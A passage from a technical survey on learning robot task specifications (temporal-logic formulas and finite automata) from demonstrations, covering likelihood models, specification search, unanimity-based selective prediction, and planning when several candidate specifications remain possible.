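$$P(\varphi\mid X)\;\propto\;\mathbf 1[p\ge r]\,\exp\!\Big(|X|\Big[p\ln\frac pr+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}\Big]\Big).$$

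The condition *p* ≥ *r* means that the expert is no worse than random. Without it, a specification and its negation would be equally probable.

This posterior can favor a task specification even when the expert fails the task in some demonstrations. Suppose the expert delivers coffee in four episodes and in a fifth goes to the office twice without delivering any. The second-stop automaton accepts all five traces and the coffee automaton accepts only four, but the coffee automaton is still about 220,000 times as probable.

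The likelihood can also favour specifications that are too restrictive. In eight-step episodes, three of the 256 action sequences deliver coffee. A specification that accepts only the expert's exact sequence therefore has three times the likelihood of the coffee automaton after one demonstration, and 243 times after five identical ones. The hypothesis class must exclude such specifications or the prior must penalise them.

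### Searching 930 formulas

*r* is slow to compute, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues order the specifications by inclusion, from the one that accepts nothing to the one that accepts everything. If two nested specifications accept the same demonstrations, the smaller one is at least as probable, because random actions satisfy it no more often than the larger one. The search therefore starts from the specification that accepts nothing and computes *r* only for specifications that accept more demonstrations than each of their immediate predecessors.

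In their experiment, a robot started with the rules that it must recharge and avoid lava. A person gave five demonstrations to teach it that it must also dry off before recharging if it has stepped in water. A small grammar generated 930 candidate formulas. The search computed *r* for 172 of them and returned the correct rule in about 95 seconds.

The search also depends on which formulas imply which others, and a SAT solver computed these implications in a separate step. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues note in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* that this step can become a bottleneck for larger classes of formulas. But the learner can reuse the result in other environments with the same events.

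### An expert who cannot control chance

The maximum-entropy model treats the expert as if it could foresee how chance events turn out. This causes no error in the corridor, where each action has only one possible outcome, but it matters if the robot can slip. The model also ignores how a demonstration failed. A robot that slips just before the charging tile gets the same factor, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), as one that never tried to reach it.

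Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, instead score each action using only what the expert could have known at the time. With ξ the history so far, the expert picks action *a* with probability *e*<sup>*Q*(ξ,*a*)−*V*(ξ)</sup>, where

$$Q(\xi,a)=\mathbb E[V(\xi')\mid \xi,a],\qquad V(\xi)=\begin{cases}\theta\,\varphi(\xi) & \text{at the end of the episode}\\ \ln\sum_a e^{Q(\xi,a)} & \text{before it.}\end{cases}$$

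Here ξ′ is the history after the next step, and φ(ξ) is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The number θ plays a similar role to α in the noisily rational model, but the learner can derive it from the expert's success rate. A higher θ makes success more likely, so a binary search finds the value that gives success rate *p*.

They tested both models on a single failed demonstration, in which the agent slipped while heading for a charging tile. The causal model made the true task more than three times as likely as each alternative. The older model ranked the true task last, below the specification that accepts everything.

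Computing *Q* and *V* directly requires a tree of all possible histories. With *A* actions, *E* possible outcomes per action and τ steps, the tree has (*AE*)<sup>τ</sup> leaves, which is about a billion for four actions, two outcomes and ten steps.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compress the tree into a binary decision diagram, a graph that evaluates a true-or-false function by testing one bit at a time. They write each action as a string of bits and each chance event as *q* coin flips, then apply two rules:

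- If two parts of the tree are identical, keep one copy.
- If a bit makes no difference to success, skip it.

Skipping an action bit adds ln 2 to *V* because the sum then contains two equal terms. Skipping a coin flip doesn't change *V*. With this correction, the diagram gives the same probabilities as the full tree.

Compression works because the past matters only through the environment state and the automaton state. With *S* environment states and *U* automaton states, the diagram has at most

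$$\tau(\log_2 A+q)\cdot 2^q\,A\,S\,U$$

nodes. This grows linearly with the length of the episode, and the time to compute the likelihood is polynomial in τ, *A*, *S*, *U* and 2<sup>*q*</sup>. The bound is loose. For an 8 × 8 gridworld with ten steps and a slip probability of 1/32, it allows about 570,000 nodes per automaton state, while the largest diagram in their experiment had 1,913.

That experiment used six unlabelled demonstrations of the recharging task, one of which failed because the agent kept slipping.

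| Rules in the specification | Log-likelihood relative to accepting everything | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| recharge, avoid lava, never recharge while wet | 27 | 577 |
| recharge, never recharge while wet | 15 | 1,842 |
| recharge | 5 | 1,628 |
| recharge, avoid lava | 4 | 523 |
| avoid lava, never recharge while wet | −2 | 1,913 |
| never recharge while wet | −10 | 850 |
| avoid lava | −22 | 1,797 |

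The true task, in the first row, is about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up. Each diagram took two seconds or less to build. However, the comparison covered only a few chosen candidates, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave open how to find good candidates and set their prior probabilities.

### Turning demonstrations into labels

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) present *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS), which searches candidate specifications for the DFA that minimises the sum of its description length and the demonstrations' surprise (their negative log-likelihood under the causal model). The description length depends mainly on the number of transitions that lead to a different state, so this prior favours self-loops, as Topper and colleagues' prior does.

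DISS repeats three steps:

1. It samples a DFA that fits a collection of labelled traces, which is empty at first.
2. It looks for a trace whose label, if reversed, would make the demonstrations less surprising.
3. It adds this trace to the collection with the reversed label.

In the second step, DISS considers every point at which the episode could have departed from the demonstrations. The likelihood depends on the candidate DFA only through the values of these departures, so its gradient shows which departures have too high a value under the candidate.

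Suppose the current candidate in the corridor example is the second-stop automaton, and the expert walks away from the office to fetch coffee. This is surprising under that candidate, because entering the office twice would have been quicker. DISS could then conjecture that the task rejects *oo*, which rules out the second-stop automaton but not the coffee automaton. Any method that finds DFAs from labelled traces, such as a SAT solver, can supply the next candidate.

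The conjectured labels may be wrong, so DISS uses a form of simulated annealing that can revise them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report that DISS efficiently identifies a DFA from only one or two demonstrations. But it must still plan with every candidate, and it aims to find one highly probable DFA rather than compute the whole posterior.

### The size principle

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, avoid planning altogether. They consider only formulas that combine three kinds of clause:

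$$\varphi=\bigwedge_{\tau}\mathbf G\,\tau\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{w}(\pi_w\to\mathbf F\,\omega_w)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{(v,w)}\big(\pi_v\to(\neg\omega_w\,\mathbf U\,\omega_v)\big).$$

The global clauses (**G**) require a condition τ, such as keeping clear of a threat, to hold at all times. The eventual clauses (**F**) require the agent to complete subtask *w* at some point if the condition π<sub>*w*</sub> applies. The ordering clauses (**U**, for "until") forbid the agent from completing *w* before *v*. The learner must infer which clauses belong to the task.

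A formula with *N* clauses has 2<sup>*N*</sup> combinations of true and false clauses, and only one makes the whole formula true. Shah and colleagues treat the combinations as equally likely, so a demonstration that satisfies the formula gets a likelihood proportional to 2<sup>*N*</sup>. This follows the size principle, under which a hypothesis that allows fewer outcomes gains more from each example that fits it.

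Suppose one formula says to put out a plate and a bowl, and another adds that the plate comes first and that the hands stay clear of the centrepiece. They have two and four clauses. Each demonstration that satisfies both multiplies the odds of the stricter formula by

$$\frac{2^4}{2^2}=4,$$

and ten such demonstrations multiply them by about a million. If a demonstration satisfies only the shorter formula, the stricter one gets a very small likelihood for it. Shah and colleagues intended one violation to cancel out four satisfying demonstrations.

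The factor 2<sup>*N*</sup> plays the same role as 1/*r* in the maximum-entropy likelihood, but it requires no knowledge of the environment. Its drawback is that it assumes every clause has a one-half probability of being satisfied by chance, however easy the clause is to satisfy. A rule to avoid a threat far from the expert's route therefore doubles the likelihood with each demonstration, just as a difficult rule does.

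### What the template and the prior exclude

The template cannot express the coffee automaton's task. With coffee and office as the two subtasks, no formula in the template accepts both *co* and *oco* but rejects *oc*. The ordering clause "no office before coffee" rejects *oco*, and without that clause the formula treats *co* and *oc* the same. The template can express a stricter task, in which visiting the office without coffee causes permanent failure. A designer could work around the limitation by defining "reaches the office with coffee" as a single event, but that would give the learner most of what it is supposed to infer.

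Shah and colleagues also compare three priors over the order of subtasks. The first allows only a single sequence, the second allows several independent sequences, and the third allows trees, in which a subtask can have several successors but only one immediate predecessor. For five subtasks, these priors allow 120, 501 and 1,296 of the 4,231 possible partial orders, so even the tree prior gives probability zero to more than two thirds of them. For example, it excludes every task in which one subtask has to wait for two unrelated ones.

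In one simulated navigation task, the agent had to visit three locations in a fixed order and two others at any time. The single-sequence prior gives this task probability zero, so its posterior probability stays zero however many demonstrations there are. Under the other two priors, the true formula is among the five most probable once there are ten or more demonstrations.

### Dinner tables and flight exercises

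Shah and colleagues sampled formulas with MCMC, using 10,000 samples per run. A run took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. In a simulated task with four locations to visit in order, a likelihood based on the size principle recovered the specification better than one that only checks whether each demonstration satisfies the formula. The simpler one favoured short, uninformative formulas.

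In a test with real data, six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces. They had to put out the pieces needed for the meal, keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. Under the prior with independent sequences, the true formula was always among the five most probable. Under the tree prior, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to come before the spoon. The task did not require this, but the learner inferred it because only four demonstrations broke that order.

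The supervised version adds labelled failures, and a formula that accepts one of them gets a very small likelihood. This exposes formulas that are too lenient, but it does little against superfluous rules, because a formula that is too strict rejects the failures as well. If formulas with four and two clauses both reject a failure, the odds of the stricter one change only by a factor of

$$\frac{2^4(2^2-1)}{2^2(2^4-1)}=0.8.$$

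Shah and colleagues tested this version on 24 simulated air-combat exercises. An expert acting as mission commander had judged whether each exercise met three objectives. The learner trained on 18 exercises at a time and predicted the expert's verdicts on the other six. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Objective | Bayesian inference, independent sequences | Recurrent neural networks |
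|---|---|---|
| gain air superiority | 0.674 | 0.533 |
| destroy the target | 0.712 | 0.533 |
| lose at most 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.877 | 0.481 |

The networks were a weak comparison because they tended to predict the most common outcome every time. When Shah and colleagues trained on all 24 exercises and scored the formulas on the same data, the F1 scores rose to between 0.918 and 0.959, which suggests some overfitting. The formulas are readable enough that a person can see where they are wrong. The one for friendly losses also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which is unrelated to the objective but often happened in successful missions.

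### Preferring small languages without probabilities

Roy and colleagues learn from successes without a prior or a likelihood. They look for a DFA with at most *n* states that accepts all the observed traces and has a minimal language, meaning that no other such DFA accepts a proper subset of its traces. The limit on states stops the learner from memorising the sample, and minimality stops it from choosing a DFA that accepts everything.

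Roy and colleagues' algorithm starts with the DFA that accepts everything and repeatedly asks a SAT solver for one with a strictly smaller language, until none exists. On samples from 28 random DFAs, it took about 14% as many rounds as an earlier algorithm that generates its own negative examples, but about the same amount of time. There can be several minimal DFAs, none of whose languages contains another's, but the algorithm returns only one. They leave finding all of them to future work.

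In *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2026), Bordais and Neider instead count how many traces of length up to 2*n* − 2 each DFA accepts. Two DFAs with at most *n* states and different languages disagree on some trace of at most that length, so a DFA with the lowest count also has a minimal language. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some DFA of the allowed size accepts all the observed traces and at most *k* traces up to that length. The proof does not cover finding a language that is minimal by inclusion, which could be easier.

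Counting is closely related to the maximum-entropy likelihood. If random actions produced every trace up to the length limit equally often, *r* would be the share of those traces that a DFA accepts. Given only successes, the most likely DFA would then be the one that accepts the fewest of these traces, so finding it is NP-hard too.

In practice, Bordais and Neider's counting algorithm was much slower than Roy and colleagues' method, which needed only about 20 rounds at worst. Counting was more useful for finding a better starting DFA, which clearly reduced the total time on three of ten hard samples.

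A preference for small languages is not enough to select the coffee automaton. Suppose the only demonstration is *co* and the learner considers DFAs with at most three states, so it measures each language by how many of the 31 traces of up to four events it contains. The coffee automaton accepts 16 of them and the second-stop automaton 22, but an automaton that accepts only traces ending in *co* accepts 7. Under that automaton, a robot that delivers the coffee and then visits the office again has failed. If the learner assumes that success is permanent, the automaton with the smallest language is the one that requires an odd number of coffees, which accepts 12 traces. The coffee automaton ranks first only if the learner also restricts itself to LTLf formulas, which cannot count modulo two.

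## Using disagreement among candidates to detect ambiguity

The methods described so far give a learner a list of candidates, a formula that all the candidates satisfy, or weights over the candidates. The learner can use any of these to judge whether the candidates agree on the label of a new trace. If they disagree, the data do not determine the label.

### Vote shares and entropy

The candidates are unanimous on a trace if they all accept it or all reject it. The vote share is the fraction of candidates that accept it. The posterior predictive probability, *p*, is the total posterior weight of the candidates that accept it. With noise-free labels and a uniform prior, this is the same as the vote share. The entropy

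$$H(w)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is 0 if the candidates are unanimous and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when *p* is one half. The table gives these quantities for Sample A and three-state DFAs, with entropies in brackets.

| Trace | Accepted by, of 54 | Probability with the loop-favouring prior | Accepted by, of the 6 with permanent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *oo* | 27 (1.00) | 25% (0.81) | 3 |
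| *cc* | 18 (0.92) | 20% (0.72) | 2 |
| *oco* | 39 (0.85) | 93% (0.37) | 5 |
| *coo* | 18 (0.92) | 60% (0.97) | 6 |

As long as the prior gives every candidate some weight, it doesn't affect which traces all the candidates label the same way, though it can change which label looks more likely when they disagree, as it does for *coo*.

The 54 candidates disagree about every trace outside Sample A, so the sample's four labels do not determine the label of any other trace. One candidate accepts all traces of two or more events, and each of those traces except *co* is rejected by at least one other candidate.

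This changes if we assume that success is permanent. All six remaining candidates then accept every continuation of *co*. They all accept seven of the 16 four-event traces: the four that begin with *co*, plus *ccco*, *ocoo* and *ooco*. Of the two strictest candidates, one requires an office visit after an odd number of coffees, and the other requires an office visit in an even-numbered place. These seven traces meet both conditions.

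If labels can be wrong, the learner should compute the entropy of the true label, not of the recorded one. At an error rate of 10%, the recorded label has an entropy of 0.47 bits even if all the candidates agree.

### Finding a trace on which two automata differ

To compare two automata, the learner runs them side by side and searches the pairs of states they can reach together, starting with the pair of start states and the empty trace. It checks the pairs in the order it found them. If exactly one state in a pair accepts, the learner returns the trace that led there. Otherwise, it follows each symbol to the next pair and adds any new pair to the queue. If no pairs are left, the automata have the same language.

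For the coffee automaton and the second-stop automaton, the search starts at (0, 0). The symbol *c* leads to (1, 1), after which the two automata behave identically. The symbol *o* leads to (0, 1), and a second *o* leads to (0, 2), where only the second-stop automaton accepts, so the search returns *oo*.

This breadth-first search always finds a shortest distinguishing trace. Automata with *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> states have *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> pairs of states, so the trace has at most *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> − 1 events. In *Remarks on Separating Words*, Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) give a tighter bound of *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> − 2 and note that it is the best possible.

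Bordais and Neider prove this limit by treating the two automata as one with *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> states. They group states that no trace of up to *i* events distinguishes. For *i* = 0 there are at most two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. Once an increase in *i* splits no group, no later increase will, so each increase before then adds at least one group. There are at most *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> groups, so the splitting ends by *i* = *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> − 2.

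A trace of at most four events can distinguish any two three-state automata that accept different traces, and some pairs among the 54 candidates need all four. For example, one pair differs only in whether *c* leads from state 2 to state 0 or to state 1. These two automata agree on every trace of up to three events but disagree on *coco*.

If the candidates are LTLf formulas, the learner need not translate them into automata first. Roy and Huang rewrite each formula after every event into the condition the rest of the trace must meet. For example, "coffee, and the office at some later step" stays the same after an office visit. After a coffee, it becomes "the office at some step from now on, or the original condition". The search then runs over pairs of rewritten formulas. In the worst case, the number of pairs is doubly exponential in the size of the formulas, but the search stops at the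 first difference. To save time, their program first tries a pool of up to 5,000 short traces.

A shortest trace does not always explain a difference well. *Deciding minimal distinguishing DFAs is NP-complete* (Martens, 2023) gives two DFAs whose shortest distinguishing trace is a run of seven *a*'s. An automaton that accepts only this trace needs at least eight states, but a two-state automaton can describe a set of traces that one DFA accepts in full and the other does not. Finding the smallest such automaton is NP-complete. The full difference between the coffee automaton and the second-stop automaton is easy to state, though, because they disagree exactly on traces with two or more office visits followed by any number of coffees. A person may find it easier to judge that pattern than to label several of its traces.

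### Testing a version space without listing it

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes how to test, without listing the candidates, whether they disagree on a new input. The test adds the input to the data with each label in turn and checks whether some hypothesis still fits. If both labels are possible, the candidates disagree. The paper applies the test to linear classifiers, for which each check is fast. For automata, each check is a call to a SAT solver.

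A learner that already has one consistent automaton needs only one solver call. For example, the coffee automaton rejects *oo*, so the learner uses it to search for a three-state automaton that fits Sample A and accepts *oo*. The second-stop automaton is one possible answer. If the solver proved that none existed, every candidate would reject *oo*.

The learner can also use a solver to check whether any disputed trace exists. The formula contains two copies of the encoding for consistent automata, variables for 2*n* − 2 unknown events, and variables for the state of each automaton after each event. It also requires the two automata to give different labels at some point along the trace. Any two candidates with different languages disagree on some trace of at most 2*n* − 2 events, so a proof that the formula has no solution shows that all the candidates have the same language. For ten states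 and two symbols, following both automata along the trace takes about 7,200 clauses. That is a small number for a solver, but proving that no solution exists could still take a long time.

*From Passive to Active FSM Inference via Checking Sequence Construction* uses a solver to construct an input sequence that distinguishes a state machine from all others within a size limit. Its prototype handled machines with up to a dozen states.

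*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) presents a fast method for detecting disagreement among candidate programs that translate questions into logical queries. The method relaxes the problem so that the candidates form a convex set, then draws two of them at random in a suitable way. With probability 1, these two disagree on every test input on which any candidates disagree. The method does not carry over to automata, because they do not form a convex set. For example, the 54 automata are evenly split on *oo*, so two drawn independently agree on it half of the time.

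More samples help, but they can't prove that all the candidates agree. If the dissenting candidates hold 1% of the posterior probability, 100 independent samples miss all of them 37% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes about 300 samples, and more if the samples come from a Markov chain. A chain may never reach some dissenting candidates, such as the isolated cycle automaton from the earlier example, the only one of the thirteen candidates that accepts *coo*.

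### Predictors that answer "I don't know"

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner reliable if its "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong. Always answering "I don't know" would be reliable, so they also require the learner to give that answer rarely. Their learner keeps a list of all the candidates and answers "yes" or "no" only when they all agree. To keep the lists short, a teacher divides a complicated concept into simple parts and teaches one part at a time. The learner can then identify which part caused an "I don't know" and request more help with it.

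El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that a learner whose answers are guaranteed to be correct can't answer more often than one that answers exactly when all the candidates agree. If two consistent candidates disagree on a trace, either could be the true task, so the learner can't be certain of any label it gives that trace.

Coverage is the probability that the learner gives an answer. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives the best possible coverage as 1 minus the probability of drawing an input on which the candidates disagree. If all 16 traces of four events are equally likely, coverage for Sample A with permanent success is 7/16, or about 44%.

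High coverage can require many more labels than low error. For a finite class *H* and a set *X* of possible traces, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that after *m* random labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage is at least

$$1-\frac1m\left((\ln 2)\min(|H|,|X|)+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

This bound depends on the size of the class itself, whereas the earlier error bound depends only on its logarithm. For the 1,054 languages of the three-state class, with δ at 5% and no limit on trace length, 95% coverage requires about 14,700 labels, while the error bound required only 200 for an error of 5%. If success is permanent, the two figures fall to about 530 and 131.

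The difference arises because a single candidate that disagrees prevents unanimity, however small its error, and different candidates can disagree on different traces. Suppose a robot produces the 256 possible traces of eight events with equal probability, and all of them fail. For each trace, the class of DFAs with at most ten states contains an automaton that accepts only that trace. The learner must therefore decline to label every eight-event trace it has not yet seen, and it needs about 770 random labels to see 95% of them. A learner that returned the smallest consistent automaton would classify all 256 traces correctly after the first label.

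The star number of a class measures how severe this problem can be. It is the largest number of traces for which the class contains one automaton and, for each trace, another that differs from it on that trace but on none of the others. The example shows that the star number of DFAs with at most ten states is at least 256. According to *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), the star number completely characterises the best rate of declining that a learner can guarantee for every distribution of inputs.

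The learner has lower coverage, but its answers remain correct when the distribution changes. This matters for an agent whose own behaviour changes after it learns. New kinds of trace may make the learner decline more often. Khani and colleagues tested this on artificial data from an adversarial distribution with noise. Unanimous prediction made no errors, while methods that chose a single model did. On GeoQuery, a standard dataset of questions, their method also made no errors, although the data violated its assumptions. It recovered 70% of the predicates and 59% of the full logical forms.

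A learner can answer more often by accepting a large enough majority, but it then loses the guarantee. With the loop-favouring prior and a 90% threshold, it would label *oco* as accepted, which would be wrong if the task required an office visit in an even-numbered position.

### When unanimous candidates are wrong

Unanimity guarantees a correct label only if the class contains the true task. The class of three-state DFAs does not contain the earlier rule that visiting the office without coffee makes the task fail permanently. If that rule is the true task and the learner assumes permanent success, all six of its candidates accept *ocoo* and *ooco*, but the true task rejects both.

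The learner can check how much a verdict depends on the size limit by allowing one more state and testing the trace again. With four states, a DFA that accepts only the traces beginning with *co* also fits Sample A. The candidates then agree only on the four of the seven traces that begin with *co*. These four verdicts follow from the label of *co* and the assumption of permanent success, so they hold for any size limit.

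The guarantee also requires correct labels. If up to *k* labels may be wrong, Khani and colleagues keep every candidate that disagrees with at most *k* labels. This adds candidates, so they all agree on fewer inputs. If one label in Sample A may be wrong, the automaton that rejects everything becomes a candidate again, and the learner can't be sure that the task accepts any trace, even *co*. A second, independent "accepted" label for *co* would rule that automaton out again.

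*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) covers the harder case in which the class may contain no perfect hypothesis. By declining some inputs, a learner can match the best hypothesis in the class on the rest. For task automata, its answers would then be only as good as those of the best available automaton. The exact method also requires finding the hypothesis with the fewest errors, which is computationally hard, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximate it.

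### Differences that the environment hides

Candidates that disagree only on traces that no episode can produce are equivalent relative to the environment. Roy and Huang give the example of Taxi, a small gridworld in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. One formula requires the taxi to deliver the passenger. Another requires it to pick up the passenger and then deliver them. The formulas have different languages, but they agree on every feasible trace because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up.

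To test for this kind of equivalence, the learner adds the environment state to the breadth-first search and follows only transitions that the environment allows. Taxi has 101 reachable states, and the two formulas need automata with two and three states, so the search visits at most 606 combinations. The limit of *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> − 2 events no longer applies, because the environment may allow only longer routes to the first difference. Some incorrect requirements that Roy and Huang tested had feasible counterexamples only on traces of 14 to 26 steps. Random episodes can easily miss such traces, so failing to find a difference by sampling does not prove equivalence.

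Candidates that are equivalent in one environment can disagree in another. Suppose someone adds a second taxi, which can also deliver the passenger. The first formula now lets the learner's taxi wait while the other taxi makes the delivery, but the second still requires a pickup. No episode in the old environment could have shown which formula is right. If the learner discarded one of them as redundant, it can no longer detect the ambiguity. A learner that may move to a new environment should therefore keep a candidate for each language and repeat the search with the new transitions.

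A difference between candidates can also stay hidden because an expert or agent has no reason to produce the traces that would reveal it, as with recharging while wet in Topper and colleagues' gridworld. These traces are feasible, so a search that includes the environment finds them even if no demonstration contains one.

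## Acting when several task automata remain possible

A robot can sometimes act safely without knowing which candidate automaton describes the true task. If it fetches coffee and then goes to the office, it succeeds under all 54 three-state DFAs that fit Sample A and under every larger automaton that does.

The robot can't always repeat an accepted trace. Suppose it had to pass through the office on its way to the coffee machine, so its trace already begins with *o*. If success is permanent, six candidates remain, and five accept *oco*. The sixth requires an office visit at an even-numbered position in the trace, so it rejects *oco*. Visiting the office once more gives *ocoo*, which all six accept, so the robot can still succeed without finding out which candidate is right.

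*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves a related result for limits on a policy's average costs. If several demonstrated policies are safe, any random mixture of them is also safe, but without further assumptions a learner can't guarantee the safety of any larger set. With automata, a robot can likewise choose at random among whole accepted traces. Joining the first half of one trace to the second half of another is riskier, because the task automaton may reject the combined trace.

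### Four ways to score a run

If no available plan satisfies every candidate, the robot needs a rule for trading them off. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, start from a probability distribution *P* over temporal-logic formulas, such as a posterior inferred from demonstrations, and propose four rules. Let *s*(*w*, φ) be 1 if the trace *w* satisfies the formula φ and −1 if it does not. The score *J* of a trace is then

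$$\begin{aligned}
\text{most likely:}\quad & J(w)=s(w,\varphi^*),\qquad \varphi^*=\arg\max_{\varphi}P(\varphi)\\
\text{maximum coverage:}\quad & J(w)=\sum_{\varphi}s(w,\varphi)\\
\text{minimum regret:}\quad & J(w)=\sum_{\varphi}P(\varphi)\,s(w,\varphi)\\
\text{chance constrained:}\quad & J(w)=\sum_{\varphi\in\Phi_\delta}P(\varphi)\,s(w,\varphi).
\end{aligned}$$

The set Φ<sub>δ</sub> contains the most probable formulas, added in order until their total probability reaches 1 − δ.

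Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, and minimum regret when a learner has inferred them from demonstrations. The other two rules need less computation when a few formulas hold most of the probability.

The minimum-regret criterion minimises average regret, although its name suggests a worst case. If *p* is the probability that *w* satisfies the true task, the average score is 2*p* − 1. Regret under a candidate is the shortfall from the best score achievable under that candidate. Those best scores don't depend on what the robot does, so maximising the average score also minimises the average regret.

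In Shah and colleagues' example, a robot can visit places *W*<sub>1</sub>, *W*<sub>2</sub> and *T*<sub>0</sub>. One candidate, with probability 0.3, requires it to visit *W*<sub>1</sub> before *W*<sub>2</sub>. The other, with probability 0.7, requires only a visit to *W*<sub>2</sub>. Both forbid *T*<sub>0</sub>. Under minimum regret, visiting *W*<sub>1</sub> and then *W*<sub>2</sub> scores 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0, and visiting *W*<sub>2</sub> alone scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The most-likely criterion gives both runs a score of 1, even though visiting *W*<sub>1</sub> first would remove a 30% risk of failure. The chance-constrained criterion keeps both candidates if δ is below 0.3. Otherwise it drops the stricter one and also ranks the two runs equally.

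### Two candidates in conflict

Here the stricter candidate implies the other, so one run can satisfy both. Suppose instead that the robot has a single cup of coffee. The task is to deliver it to the north office with probability 0.6 and to the south office with probability 0.4. Under each candidate, spilling the coffee or delivering it to the other office is a permanent failure. The floor on the way north is slippery, and the robot spills the coffee there half the time.

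Under the most-likely criterion, the robot goes north, since only a delivery there can satisfy the more probable candidate. Under minimum regret, it goes south, because the probability of success is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for going north and 0.4 for going south. It also goes south under maximum coverage, because it is certain to satisfy one candidate there. Under the chance-constrained criterion, it goes north if δ is at least 0.4 and south otherwise.

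With δ = 0.1, the robot follows a "chance-constrained" plan that fails 60% of the time. This is possible because δ limits the probability of the formulas that the robot ignores, not the probability that the plan fails.

### One reward machine for all the candidates

To plan with any of these criteria, the robot has to track its progress under each candidate. Shah and colleagues therefore run the candidates' automata side by side. Each state of the combined machine consists of one state per candidate, and every event updates all of them. Once the verdict for every candidate is final, the machine gives the score *J* as reward. This combined machine is a reward machine, so an agent can learn with it in the usual way.

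The stricter candidate in the example above needs four states: nothing done yet, *W*<sub>1</sub> visited, satisfied, and failed. The other candidate needs three. That makes 12 pairs, but a search from the start finds only five:

| Stricter candidate | Looser candidate | Minimum-regret reward |
|---|---|---|
| nothing done yet | nothing done yet | 0 |
| *W*<sub>1</sub> visited | nothing done yet | 0 |
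| satisfied | satisfied | 1.0 |
| failed | satisfied | 0.4 |
| failed | failed | −1.0 |

No run can satisfy the stricter candidate and fail the looser one, so the search never builds that pair.

In the worst case, *k* candidates with *n* states each produce *n*<sup>*k*</sup> combinations of states. Related candidates usually produce far fewer. The six candidates for Sample A with permanent success have 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 combinations, but only 19 are reachable, according to a hand count. In one of these, all six candidates accept, and a shortest path to it from the combination after a first office visit gives the plan *ocoo*.

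The combined machine gives no reward while the candidates are undecided, so under minimum regret the robot with one cup scores 0 for holding the cup forever, compared with −0.4 for going north and −0.2 for going south. If the robot is free to wait, it will never deliver the coffee. More generally, a minimum-regret agent prefers inaction whenever its best plan is more likely to fail than to succeed. A designer who wants the robot to attempt the delivery anyway has to penalise an unfinished episode.

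### From a toy world to a dinner table

Shah and colleagues first compared the criteria in a world with a start state and four places, *T*<sub>0</sub>, *W*<sub>0</sub>, *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub>. The agent can choose any of these places as its next destination. In one test, three candidates had probabilities 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35 and required a visit to *W*<sub>0</sub>, *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> respectively. All three forbade *T*<sub>0</sub>. With the most-likely criterion, the agent always visited *W*<sub>0</sub> but not necessarily *W*<sub>1</sub> or *W*<sub>2</sub>. With maximum coverage or minimum regret, it visited all three, and every possible order occurred. With δ = 0.3, the chance-constrained criterion dropped the candidate that required *W*<sub>1</sub>, and the agent always visited *W*<sub>0</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub>.

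In another test, no run satisfied every candidate. Two candidates with a combined probability of 0.2 forbade *W*<sub>2</sub> and required a visit to *W*<sub>0</sub> or *W*<sub>1</sub>, and a third, with probability 0.8, required *W*<sub>2</sub>. The agent satisfied the two improbable candidates under maximum coverage and the probable one under minimum regret. Counting candidates equally is therefore risky if the list comes from a solver or a sampler, because near-copies of one task are counted separately.

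The larger experiment used the dinner-table task with eight pieces. Its belief was a posterior from 30 of the human demonstrations over 25 candidate formulas, of which the true one was only the fourth most probable. In simulation, placing a piece succeeded 80% of the time. The minimum-regret machine had 3,025 states, whereas a full product of the 25 automata would have had about 34 million even if each had only two. The environment had 256 states, so its product with the minimum-regret machine had 774,400.

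The table gives the results of 20,000 simulated runs for each criterion.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Machine states | Runs that broke a rule | Different orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules. The agent that relied on it broke a rule in half of its runs, about as expected if the missing order were left to chance. On a real robot arm, this agent broke a rule in 8 of 20 runs, while the other agents broke none.

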